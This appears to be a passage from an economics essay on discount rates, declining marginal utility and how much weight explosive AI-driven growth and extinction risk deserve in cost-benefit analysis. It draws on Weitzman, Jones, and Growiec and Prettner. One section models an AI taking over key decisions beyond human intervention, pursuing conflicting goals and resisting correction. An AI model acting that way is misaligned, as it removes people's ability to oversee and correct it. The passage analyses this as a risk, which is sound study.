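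Christian Gollier, an economist in Toulouse, turned the calculation round. He began Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, with a project that returns a certain 1 percent a year for 200 years and turns $1 into about $7. The alternative is to put the dollar into the capital market, where experts are evenly split between a return of zero and a return of 5 percent. The dollar then becomes either $1 or about $17,000. The market's expected payoff is about 1,200 times the project's, so a planner who averages future values should reject the project. The rate implied by this method is

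*R* = (1/*t*) ln E[*e*^(*rt*)]

and it rises with the horizon, towards the highest possible rate.

The two formulas differ only in their signs, but their results become very different. In the next table, the return is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent.

| Years | Rate from averaging present values | Rate from averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 percent | 3.20 percent |
| 50 | 2.13 percent | 3.87 percent |
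| 100 | 1.67 percent | 4.33 percent |
| 200 | 1.35 percent | 4.65 percent |
| 500 | 1.14 percent | 4.86 percent |

A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $67,700 today under the first method and $91 under the second. A government could therefore justify very different climate policies by choosing between the two methods.

Gollier wrote that he and Weitzman were probably both wrong, because neither rule refers to what people want. The rules also make different generations bear the risk. When a planner averages future values, the present generation invests a fixed sum and its descendants get whatever the market yields. When a planner averages present values, the descendants get a guaranteed sum, and the present generation bears the uncertainty about how much it must set aside to provide it.

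### How the puzzle was resolved

The two economists later settled the matter together. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, measure costs and benefits by how much an extra dollar adds to people's wellbeing, which economists call marginal utility. Someone must decide whether to pay a small cost *δ* now for a certain benefit *ε* in year *t*. Immediately afterwards, everyone learns which return *r* capital will earn from then on. The project is worth doing if

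*ε* × E[marginal utility in year *t*] ≥ *δ* × E[marginal utility now]

The next step uses the fact that people adjust their saving once they know the return. They keep adjusting until they can't gain by moving another dollar between dates. At that point a dollar spent now adds exactly as much wellbeing as the *e*^(*rt*) dollars it would have grown into:

marginal utility now = *e*^(*rt*) × marginal utility in year *t*

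This equation lets us write the decision rule entirely in today's dollars or entirely in year-*t* dollars. The first version looks like Weitzman's formula and the second like Gollier's, except that both multiply each scenario's probability by the marginal utility of a dollar in that scenario. The two versions give the same discount rate, which falls towards the lowest possible value as the horizon lengthens.

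The case of a 1 or 5 percent return over 200 years shows how the adjustment works. Assume that utility rises with the logarithm of spending. People then spend the same amount today whatever return they learn of, and Weitzman's original formula is exactly right. A dollar in year 200 is worth far less in the high-return world, where people have become enormously rich. Adjusting for this reduces that world's weight in the future-value average from one half to about 1 in 3,000. The expected payoff from investing $1 today drops from about $11,000 to $14.80. This implies an annual rate of (1/200) ln 14.8, or 1.35 percent, the same as Weitzman's method gives.

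Freeman (2009), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, took the same side of the dispute without assuming that anyone dislikes risk. His planner is indifferent to risk at any given date but prefers to spread consumption evenly over time, and that preference alone makes a dollar less useful in a richer future. He proved that a planner who averages future values will sometimes reject projects that raise expected utility.

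Freeman also illustrates the problem with two investors who hold identical government bonds, one of whom is less sure of the interest rate. If each averages over the rates that seem possible, the less informed investor calculates a higher expected future value for the same bonds. With a standard error of 1 percentage point, an investor would on average overstate the value after 100 years by a factor of 1.6, and with a standard error of 2 points, by a factor of 7.4. Averaging over a wide range of growth forecasts can inflate expected income in the same way, because adding uncertainty on both sides of a forecast raises the average even if nothing has made people richer.

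Hepburn and Groom (2007) resolved the puzzle differently. In *Gamma discounting and expected net future value*, they argued that Weitzman and Gollier were valuing projects from different dates, and that the discount rate still falls with the horizon once the date is fixed. Freeman objected that this gives a planner no way to choose the date. In Gollier and Weitzman's version, the choice makes no difference because people have already arranged their spending so that a dollar is equally useful to them at every date.

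That version rests on strong assumptions. The new rate of return must be permanent, or at least very long-lasting. Gollier (2009) found in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* that the discount rate should be the same at every horizon if one year's return carries no information about the next year's. People must also be able to revise their saving freely after they learn the return, which real households and governments do imperfectly. Finally, the project must be small, and its benefit must not depend on which scenario occurs.

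The last assumption matters most for growth. Some benefits stay the same size in a boom, but others grow with the economy, and the resolution doesn't automatically apply to those. We can still weight each dollar by how much it is worth to the people who receive it. The original 87 percent figure comes from giving every dollar the same weight, including dollars that go to people 237 times as rich as anyone is today.

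### Declining marginal utility

Declining marginal utility is the assumption that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. Economists usually describe it with a single number, γ. If *c* is income as a multiple of today's, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−γ) times as much as today. At γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If income doubles, it is worth half as much at γ = 1 and a quarter as much at γ = 2. If income grows to 237 times today's, it is worth 1/237 as much at γ = 1 and about 1/56,000 as much at γ = 2.

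Adding up these marginal gains gives the utility of a whole income, measured from today's level:

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln *c* when γ = 1

The 30-year example then looks like this.

| γ | Gain over today if growth is ordinary | Gain over today if growth is fast | Fast case's share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 236 | 94 percent |
| 1 | 0.59 | 5.47 | 33 percent |
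| 2 | 0.45 | 0.996 | 10 percent |

(The top row gives 94 percent where the earlier figure was 87 because it leaves out the income people already have. The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

The fast case is about 290 times as good as the ordinary one at γ = 0, 9 times as good at γ = 1, and only a little more than twice as good at γ = 2. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however high income rises. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 1 on this scale, and thirty years of ordinary 2 percent growth reaches 45 percent of it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a fully automated economy whose output grows by 20 to 30 percent a year. Even that abundance has a finite value in their baseline model, which limits the risk a planner should take to get it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones likewise finds that models justify much less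 risk for the sake of higher consumption when γ is 2 or more.

Estimates of γ for Britain and the United States tend to centre on about 1.5. Economists infer them from how people save, how they buy food and insurance, how governments tax different incomes, and how happy people at different incomes say they are. Hammitt (2026) warns that each method relies on strong assumptions that its users don't always recognise, and suggests that analysts will have to choose weights partly by judgment. Still, the expected-income argument needs a γ of 0, which is far from the usual estimates. With a γ of 1.5, the fast case supplies 16 percent of the expected gain.

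### When good and bad years accumulate

In the 30-year example, the world settles on one growth rate at the start. An extreme outcome can also come from an unusually long run of good or bad years. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, studied which runs of luck matter to someone who makes a plan now to maximize expected utility in the distant future. They found that over very long horizons, only one mix of good and bad years matters. That mix is luckier than normal when γ is below 1 and unluckier when γ is above 1. At γ = 1, it is the mix that will almost certainly occur.

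In one of their examples, a stock gains 10 percent in a good year and loses 80 percent in a bad one, and each year has a 5 percent chance of being bad. An investor who holds the stock for a very long time will almost certainly see their wealth grow by about 1 percent a year, but average wealth across all possible outcomes grows by 5.5 percent a year.

| γ | Share of bad years that determines expected utility | Growth rate the investor would consider just as good |
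|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 percent | 5.5 percent a year |
| 1 | 5 percent | 1 percent a year |
| 2 | 22 percent | −10 percent a year |

An investor with γ = 0 is effectively planning for histories with about one bad year in a hundred. The chance of at most one bad year in a given century is about 4 percent, and the chance of that rate continuing shrinks towards zero as more centuries pass. An investor with γ = 2 is effectively planning for histories with more than one bad year in five, which also become less likely over time.

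Declining marginal utility therefore changes which rare events drive expected-utility reasoning, but it doesn't stop rare events from driving it. For γ above 1, slow growth and ruin dominate expected utility, as spectacular growth does at γ = 0. Eden and colleagues also consider people who fear ruin and whose utility also has no upper limit, and for them both kinds of rare event can matter at once. They take no position on whether it is rational to plan this way, and suggest that expected-utility reasoning may stop being plausible over such long horizons.

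### The kind of action matters

Most decisions concern something smaller than which of the two cases occurs, such as whether to build a better road or start a savings plan. For these decisions, the weight of the fast case depends heavily on whether the benefit grows with the economy.

Take an act that raises everyone's income by 1 percent in year 30, whichever case comes about. Better schools or courts might do this. In the fast case the benefit is 131 times as many dollars as in the ordinary one, because incomes are 131 times as high. Each of those dollars is worth 131^γ times less. The fast case's contribution, relative to the ordinary one, is therefore

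(0.05/0.95) × 131^(1−γ)

At γ = 0, the odds are 6.9 to 1 in favour of the fast case, which gives the familiar 87 percent. At γ = 1, the two effects cancel exactly, so the fast case's share equals its probability.

Other acts, such as buying an inflation-protected government bond, can deliver one inflation-adjusted dollar in year 30 in either case. The fast case then brings no extra dollars to make up for each dollar's lower value, so the ratio becomes (0.05/0.95) × 131^(−γ).

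| Fast case's share of | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over today | 94 percent | 33 percent | 16 percent | 10 percent |
| The value of 1 percent more income for everyone | 87 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.04 percent |
| The value of one more dollar | 5 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.004 percent | 0.0003 percent |

The fast case has a 5 percent probability throughout, so it gets extra weight only when its share exceeds 5 percent. An act that raises all incomes by the same percentage gives the fast case extra weight only if γ is below 1. An act that delivers a fixed dollar never gives it extra weight, and at any γ above zero the fast case's share is less than 5 percent. The 0.04 percent in the bottom row matches the share found earlier by averaging present values, because discounting at the economy's growth rate shrinks a dollar in the same way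 as γ = 1 does.

A bigger boom would further shrink the fast case's share of the value of a 1 percent raise. With growth of 30 percent a year instead of 20, incomes would reach about 2,600 times today's level, and at γ = 2 that share would drop from 0.04 to 0.004 percent. In Pascal's wager, a larger prize always strengthens the case for betting, but here a larger boom weakens it because extra income hardly matters to people who are already that rich.

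The August 2026 bet on US growth, whose terms appear in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), pays a fixed dollar amount. The earlier break-even probability of 27 percent assumed γ = 1 and a bettor whose income would be 50 percent higher after a boom. At γ = 2, it would be 36 percent. If the same bet paid out only after 30 years of 20 percent growth, the break-even probability at γ = 1 would be 97 percent. The real bet is far more reasonable because it would pay near the start of a boom, before most of the increase in incomes.

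### How far γ can be stretched

All of these figures use the same value of γ for every income from today's level to 237 times that level. No national economy has come close to the top of that range, and researchers have estimated γ from people whose incomes differ much less.

The economist Philip Trammell raises a more basic worry in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists could measure how much each additional horse adds to people's wellbeing and extend the curve as far as they liked. But the curve wouldn't account for antibiotics or aeroplanes, and a society that had those might benefit much more from its higher income than the curve predicted. Thirty years of 20 percent growth would presumably bring many products that nobody sells today, so marginal utility may fall more slowly than present-day estimates of γ imply.

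The figure of 237 is less reliable than it looks. Statisticians measure growth in real consumption by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If a good makes up 20 percent of spending and people consume 1 percent more of it, real consumption rises by 0.2 percent. Trammell notes that the resulting series behaves well only if everyone has the same preferences and if, at constant prices, people keep dividing their spending in the same proportions as they get richer. Neither condition is plausible for a society that becomes 237 times richer. The series could show that increase even if people disagreed widely about how much better off they were.

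This helps supporters of the growth argument somewhat. If new products kept γ effectively at 0.5, the fast case would get 38 percent of the weight for an act that raised all incomes by 1 percent, well above its probability. But supporters would need to argue that γ is below 1 over the whole range, and most of the evidence from actual incomes is against that. New products also make little difference for fixed-dollar benefits, where the fast case's share is about 0.5 percent even at γ = 0.5.

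### Which arguments survive

The broadest version of the argument, that fast growth deserves extra weight because incomes would be so high, fails at ordinary values of γ. Suppose a society can give up some income in the ordinary case in return for more income in the fast case. Utility has an upper limit, and people in the fast case are already close to it, so more income adds little to their utility. At γ = 2, the society should give up at most 0.04 percent of its income in the ordinary case, even for an unlimited increase in the fast case. At γ = 1.5, it should give up at most about 0.9 percent.

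There is still a case for making fast growth more likely. Doing so moves people from 1.8 times today's income to 237 times, instead of adding a little to incomes that are already enormous. Raising the probability of the fast case from 5 to 6 percent would be worth as much as raising all incomes by 17 percent at γ = 0, 5 percent at γ = 1 and 1.1 percent at γ = 2. A government might reasonably spend a lot to get benefits this large. But this is an ordinary argument for economic growth, and it isn't Pascalian at γ = 2, because the fast case is then only about twice as good as the ordinary one.

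Preparation can also be worth extra weight if it is far more effective in a boom. At γ = 1, an act must raise incomes by a larger percentage in the fast case than in the ordinary one. At γ = 2, the percentage must be more than 131 times as large, which means more than 17,000 times as many dollars. An act that does nothing in the ordinary case meets this condition automatically, but it still has to justify its cost, and at γ = 2 the 0.04 percent ceiling still applies.

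The strongest version of the argument concerns people who don't share in the boom. Average income could reach 237 times today's level while some workers lose their jobs and have no shares or other capital to live on. Suppose a worker's income would be half of today's level in the fast case and 1.8 times today's level in the ordinary one. The fast case has a probability of only 5 percent, but it accounts for 16 percent of the expected value of giving that worker one dollar at γ = 1, and 41 percent at γ = 2. A higher γ increases the fast case's weight here because the dollar goes to someone who has become poorer. This supports unemployment insurance, or giving workers a stake in the companies that would profit. The same reasoning supports insuring against fast growth and against a slump that would leave the worker equally poor.

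## What if the same scenarios could also end in catastrophe?

A technology powerful enough to make everyone rich might also be powerful enough to kill everyone. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) quotes the economist Charles Jones as suggesting that a world with very fast growth may also be one with a real risk of extinction. If so, anyone who gives a fast-growth scenario extra weight also has to give extra weight to the disasters that could happen in it.

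Declining marginal utility reduces the weight of large income gains and increases the weight of large losses. Suppose people can keep today's income or take a gamble that would either multiply it by 237, as in the earlier 30-year boom, or cut it to a tenth.

| γ | Gain if the gamble succeeds | Loss if it fails | Highest chance of failure worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 236 | 0.9 | 99.6 percent |
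| 1 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 70 percent |
| 2 | 1.0 | 9 | 10 percent |
| 3 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 1 percent |

At γ = 2, the gain can never exceed 1, but the loss has no limit. It is 99 if income falls to a hundredth of today's level and 999 if income falls to a thousandth. Unless the loss is capped, a bad enough outcome can outweigh any boom, however unlikely that outcome is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) turned this into a theorem about climate change. He asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra dollar in the distant future, whatever happens in between. The dollar is worth most if the future is poor, so the answer depends on how likely very poor futures are.

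Let *Y* be the total growth of consumption between now and then, measured so that future consumption is *e*^*Y* times today's. Leaving aside impatience, the extra dollar is worth

E[*e*^(−γ*Y*)]

today. If *Y* follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals *e*^(−γμ + γ²σ²/2), which is finite. Terrible futures are possible under a normal curve, but their probability shrinks so fast that they hardly matter.

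But people have to estimate σ from a limited record, and the true spread may be wider than the record suggests. Averaging over the possible values of σ produces a curve with fatter tails, on which extreme outcomes are much more likely. Weitzman showed that the tails stay fatter even when people update their estimates correctly as evidence comes in. More evidence makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a normal curve's.

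A simplified example shows why this matters. At γ = 2, each time consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much. Suppose that, with a fat tail, the probability of exactly *k* halvings is 1 percent divided by *k*⁴. With a thin tail, it is 1 percent divided by 2^(*k*²−1), so it starts at the same 1 percent but then falls roughly as a normal curve does. The last two columns show the value of an extra dollar multiplied by the probability under each tail.

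| Consumption falls to | Value of a dollar | Contribution, fat tail | Contribution, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.0000006 |
| 1/1,024 | about 1 million | 1.05 | practically zero |
| about 1/1,000,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 69,000 | practically zero |

With the fat tail, the contributions eventually grow from one row to the next, so their sum grows without limit. People should then give up almost everything they own to deliver one more dollar to the future. Weitzman concluded that this kind of uncertainty can easily outweigh discounting in climate policy.

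Here the low-growth tail determines expected utility, whereas arguments for giving fast growth extra weight rely on the high-growth tail. A fat high-growth tail makes expected income infinite, and it also makes expected utility infinite if γ is below 1. If γ is above 1, a fat low-growth tail makes expected utility negative infinity. If γ is exactly 1, expected utility is finite in Weitzman's setting as long as average growth is finite. So great uncertainty about growth is not, by itself, a reason to focus on booms.

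### How the critics put a limit on the loss

The Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but questioned how often it applies, describing the theorem as holding only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). The result in the example depends heavily on both. With the thin tail, disasters of all sizes together add only about 0.06 to the value of a future dollar, which would be worth about 1 if consumption stayed at today's level.

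Thin tails are also an assumption, though, because a short record of ordinary outcomes can't establish how likely extreme ones are. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman asked how far this assumption might mislead economists when combined with the usual formula for climate damage.

The second condition is that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and that further losses keep getting more painful as it does. A floor under consumption makes the loss finite even with a fat tail. In the example, if consumption can't fall below 1/32 of today's level, disasters add about 0.10 to the value of a future dollar. With a floor of about a thousandth, they add 4.8, and with a floor of about a millionth, they add roughly 500,000. The result then depends on where the floor is, and nobody has much evidence about that.

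One way to choose a limit is to look at what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies use a value of about $10 million. At that price, preventing a one-in-a-million risk of everyone dying is worth $10 per person. That is a lot of money across a whole country, but far less than everything people own.

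Weitzman had anticipated this reply. His formal proof includes a lower limit on consumption tied to a number like the value of a statistical life, and the expected loss grows without limit as that number rises. The value for one person is estimated from the small risks people take at work or on the road, and a society might pay more than the sum of its members' values to avoid extinction. But people accept small risks of death for modest benefits every day, which conflicts with an infinite value.

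Weitzman answered Nordhaus's first criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). In a later symposium to which Nordhaus also contributed, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. The idea that survives the criticism is that even unlikely disasters can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. How much they dominate it depends on the value of what people could lose.

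### Jones's gamble

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses the value of life to assess fast growth. In its simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year. Each year of use also brings a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and gains 10 percent, so it is worth doing at first. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so the value of life rises relative to consumption. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

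How soon that happens depends on γ. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's, and *v* the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

- At γ = 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's, after 40 years. The chance of extinction along the way is 33 percent.
- At γ = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's, after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

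At γ = 3, the acceptable risk is only 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year brings a loss equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent, so society should never turn the AI on at any of these values of γ. With logarithmic utility, this small increase in the estimated risk changes the recommendation from forty years of use to none.

People with different incomes would also disagree. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone with twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would accept less than 0.8 percent. Jones told Gilson that AI entrepreneurs may also be more tolerant of risk than the average person, in which case they might take gambles that most people exposed to the risk would refuse.

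### If AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, the economy grows at an ordinary 2 percent. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that his planner would accept.

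| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does. Longer lives increase the justified risk much more, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional dollars do.

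Most of this effect comes from longer lives rather than growth. In the ordinary case, Jones discounts future utility at 2 percent a year, and the death rate accounts for 1 point of that. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent. A constant stream of one unit of utility a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 at the first rate and 1/0.015 = 66.7 at the second. A 25 percent risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the second stream to 50, so society could accept that much risk in exchange for longer lives even if incomes never rose.

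This makes the answer very sensitive to the discount rate. Jones also tries rates of 0.55 percent without the AI and 0.05 percent with it. The acceptable risk then rises above 90 percent at every γ in the table if the AI delivers both longer lives and infinite consumption. If it delivers only infinite consumption, the lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, because the future that could be lost is worth more.

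The planner in these models treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10 percent of people dying for certain. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his figures suggest. His argument for accepting a 1 in 4 risk also depends on AI delivering the medical advances. A boom that made everyone rich without helping them live longer would justify far less risk.

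### Paying to reduce the risk

The choice so far has been whether to use the AI. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop it anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of a year's output as people cut back their activity to avoid the virus. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but the loss shows that people will give up a lot of income to reduce a risk of that size.

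At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. How much to spend then depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's main example makes three assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction, which comes due in ten years.
- Safety work could remove half of that risk at most.
- Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part.

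The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of output each year for the ten years. That reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Since the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The average best share was 8.1 percent of output, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent. In a third of them, the best amount was zero. This happens when the risk is very low or safety work achieves very little. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if

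*share of removable risk eliminated by one year's output* × *years* × *value of removing the risk, in years of output* > 1

In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing. By this approximation, the break-even risk is about a third of 1 percent, whereas a Pascalian argument would recommend spending at any probability.

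The weak point in Jones's argument is that he has to assume how effective safety work is, because nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces extinction risk. Still, his result shows that large safety spending can make sense without astronomical stakes or any belief in explosive growth.

### A tree of scenarios

Growiec and Prettner, whose model of a fully automated economy came up earlier, divide the danger into four questions. Will AI that can do all economically valuable work arrive in the period considered (*p*₁)? If it does, will it take over the main decisions, so that people can no longer intervene (*p*₂)? If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃)? And if they don't, will it resist correction when something later goes wrong (*p*₄)? The probability of catastrophe is

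*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

In Growiec and Prettner's tree, growth explodes only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The best and worst outcomes are therefore on the same branch. They give the tree several sets of probabilities, chosen to roughly match well-known people's overall estimates of the danger, but stress that the individual numbers are their own illustrations. Multiplying out four of the sets gives these results.

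| Growiec and Prettner's label | *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | Catastrophe | Safe growth explosion | Share of takeovers that end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19 percent | 6 percent | 75 percent |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20 percent | 10.5 percent | 65 percent |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15 percent | 65 percent | 19 percent |
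| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 percent | 1.6 percent | 19 percent |

The last column matters most for deciding whether to pursue explosive growth. The third and fourth rows give very different chances of catastrophe, but a takeover is equally dangerous in both. The overall risk can be low simply because the technology probably won't arrive, even if it would be dangerous if it did.

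Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner should accept. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction is at least 196 years away. At γ = 1, the highest acceptable immediate risk is 45 percent.

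The 0.28 percent is much lower than Jones's figures, even though he often uses a higher γ, mainly because the two models place different values on being alive. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value with their other assumptions raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent and lowers the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 196 years to about 63. Their conclusion that the technology must be almost completely safe depends heavily on a value of life far above the one Jones takes from US policy.

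### What a planner would give up

They also calculate what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. For these calculations they use γ = 1, which they consider conservative. To avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 71 percent of consumption if growth after a takeover is 5 percent, 87.5 percent if it is 30 percent, and 91 percent if it is 40 percent.

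Faster growth raises the figure because it makes survival more valuable. At γ = 1, giving up a fixed share of consumption costs the same utility each year, however rich people are. The utility lost to extinction, on the other hand, is larger if people would otherwise have become very rich. If *k* is the share of consumption people keep and *g* is the growth rate, their result follows from

ln(1/*k*) = 0.1 × (10.76 + *g*/0.03)

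The 0.1 is the risk, 10.76 is the value of a year of life at today's income, and *g*/0.03 is what growth adds to that value. At 30 percent growth, the right side is 2.08, so people would give up 87.5 percent. With Jones's six in place of 10.76, the planner would still make an enormous sacrifice, giving up 54 percent at 5 percent growth and 80 percent at 30 percent growth.

The effect of growth on people's willingness to pay for safety depends on utility having no ceiling. If γ is above 1, the future is worth only a little more at 30 percent growth than at 5 percent, so faster growth gives people little extra reason to pay. They may still have a strong reason to pay, but it comes from the value of being alive at all.

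### The case that faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology can reduce the total risk of extinction. Suppose the danger each year depends only on which technologies exist. A world with nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent nuclear war, for example, is dangerous for as long as it stays that way. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each stage and face half the total risk there.

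This works only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast technology advances. Stopping its advance doesn't help either, since a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety to improve. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and will give up more of it to stay alive. In their model, the yearly risk first rises with technology, then falls as society spends more on protection. It falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if γ is above 1, the same assumption that makes a boom less valuable.

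In their numerical example, γ is 1.5, growth is 2 percent and today's risk is 0.1 percent a year, which gives about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger. This benefit is small compared with the risks in Jones's gamble.

The argument also assumes that safety measures keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where they don't. In their example, protective policies improve as time passes, regardless of how fast technology advances, and faster technological progress turns a future that people might survive into one where catastrophe is certain. If governments need a fixed number of years to learn how to regulate a new technology, speeding it up could be very dangerous.

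Developing something new may also be dangerous in itself. If each experiment carries its own risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk unless haste makes each one riskier, in which case the total rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can widen the range of cases in which speed helps, but they consider the overall effect ambiguous. They also say they aren't arguing against regulation, which produces most of the added safety in their model.

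Jones disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner less than it seems. Jones compares building a dangerous technology with never building it, while they mostly compare reaching the same technologies sooner with reaching them later. Someone can consistently think that a technology is too dangerous to build and also that, if people will build it anyway, they shouldn't linger in the dangerous period before protections exist.

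### Speeding up or slowing down

The 30-year example shows how one scenario can support opposite policies. Suppose pushing ahead with AI has a 5 percent chance of starting the boom, in which incomes reach 237 times today's level. The boom also brings a one-off risk of extinction. Without the boom, growth stays ordinary whether or not anyone pushes ahead. The net benefit below assumes that the boom starts, uses Jones's value of six for a year of life, and counts only people's situation in year 30.

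| Risk of extinction in the boom | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| 5 percent | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| 10 percent | +3.7 | −0.15 |
| 50 percent | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The expected benefit of pushing ahead is each number multiplied by 5 percent, which never changes its sign. The fast-growth scenario accounts for the entire difference between the two options, so it has as much extra weight as a scenario can have, but that weight doesn't determine which option to choose. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, a planner with γ = 1 should push ahead, and one with γ = 2 should hold back.

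The two planners would also disagree about delay. Suppose society could postpone the boom by ten years and use the time to make it safer. Incomes in year 30 would then be about 47 times today's level instead of 237. The planner with γ = 1 would reject the delay even if it removed the entire 10 percent risk, while the planner with γ = 2 would accept it if it lowered the risk to 9.8 percent. If waiting carried its own danger of 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the planner with γ = 2 would accept the delay only if it lowered the risk to about 8.9 percent.

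## What if growth brings more lives rather than higher incomes?

Declining marginal utility limits how much value a boom can add through higher incomes, because the extra dollars go to people who are already rich, but it doesn't limit the value of adding people. If the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, a world with twice as many people living equally good lives is twice as good, whatever γ is.

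In the 30-year example, output has a 5 percent chance of reaching 237 times today's level and otherwise reaches 1.8 times. So far, all of that output has gone into higher incomes for the same people. If it instead supports more people at today's income, then with γ = 2 and Jones's value of six for a year of life, total welfare changes as follows.

| What growth brings | Total welfare if growth is ordinary | Total welfare if growth is fast | Fast case's share of expected welfare |
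|---|---|---|---|
| Higher incomes | 1.07 times today's | 1.17 times | 5 percent |
| More people at today's income | 1.8 times | 237 times | 87 percent |

In the first row, a year of life is worth 6 at today's income, and extra income can add at most 1. In the second row, the total has no such limit, and the fast case is back at 87 percent, as it was when we averaged incomes without adjusting for γ.

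Modern economies don't turn output into people this way. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports that the global fertility rate has fallen from over 5 births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Growth would bring vastly more lives only if it produced something new, such as settlements around other stars or computers that run conscious minds, and if humanity survived long enough to use them.

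### How many people there could be

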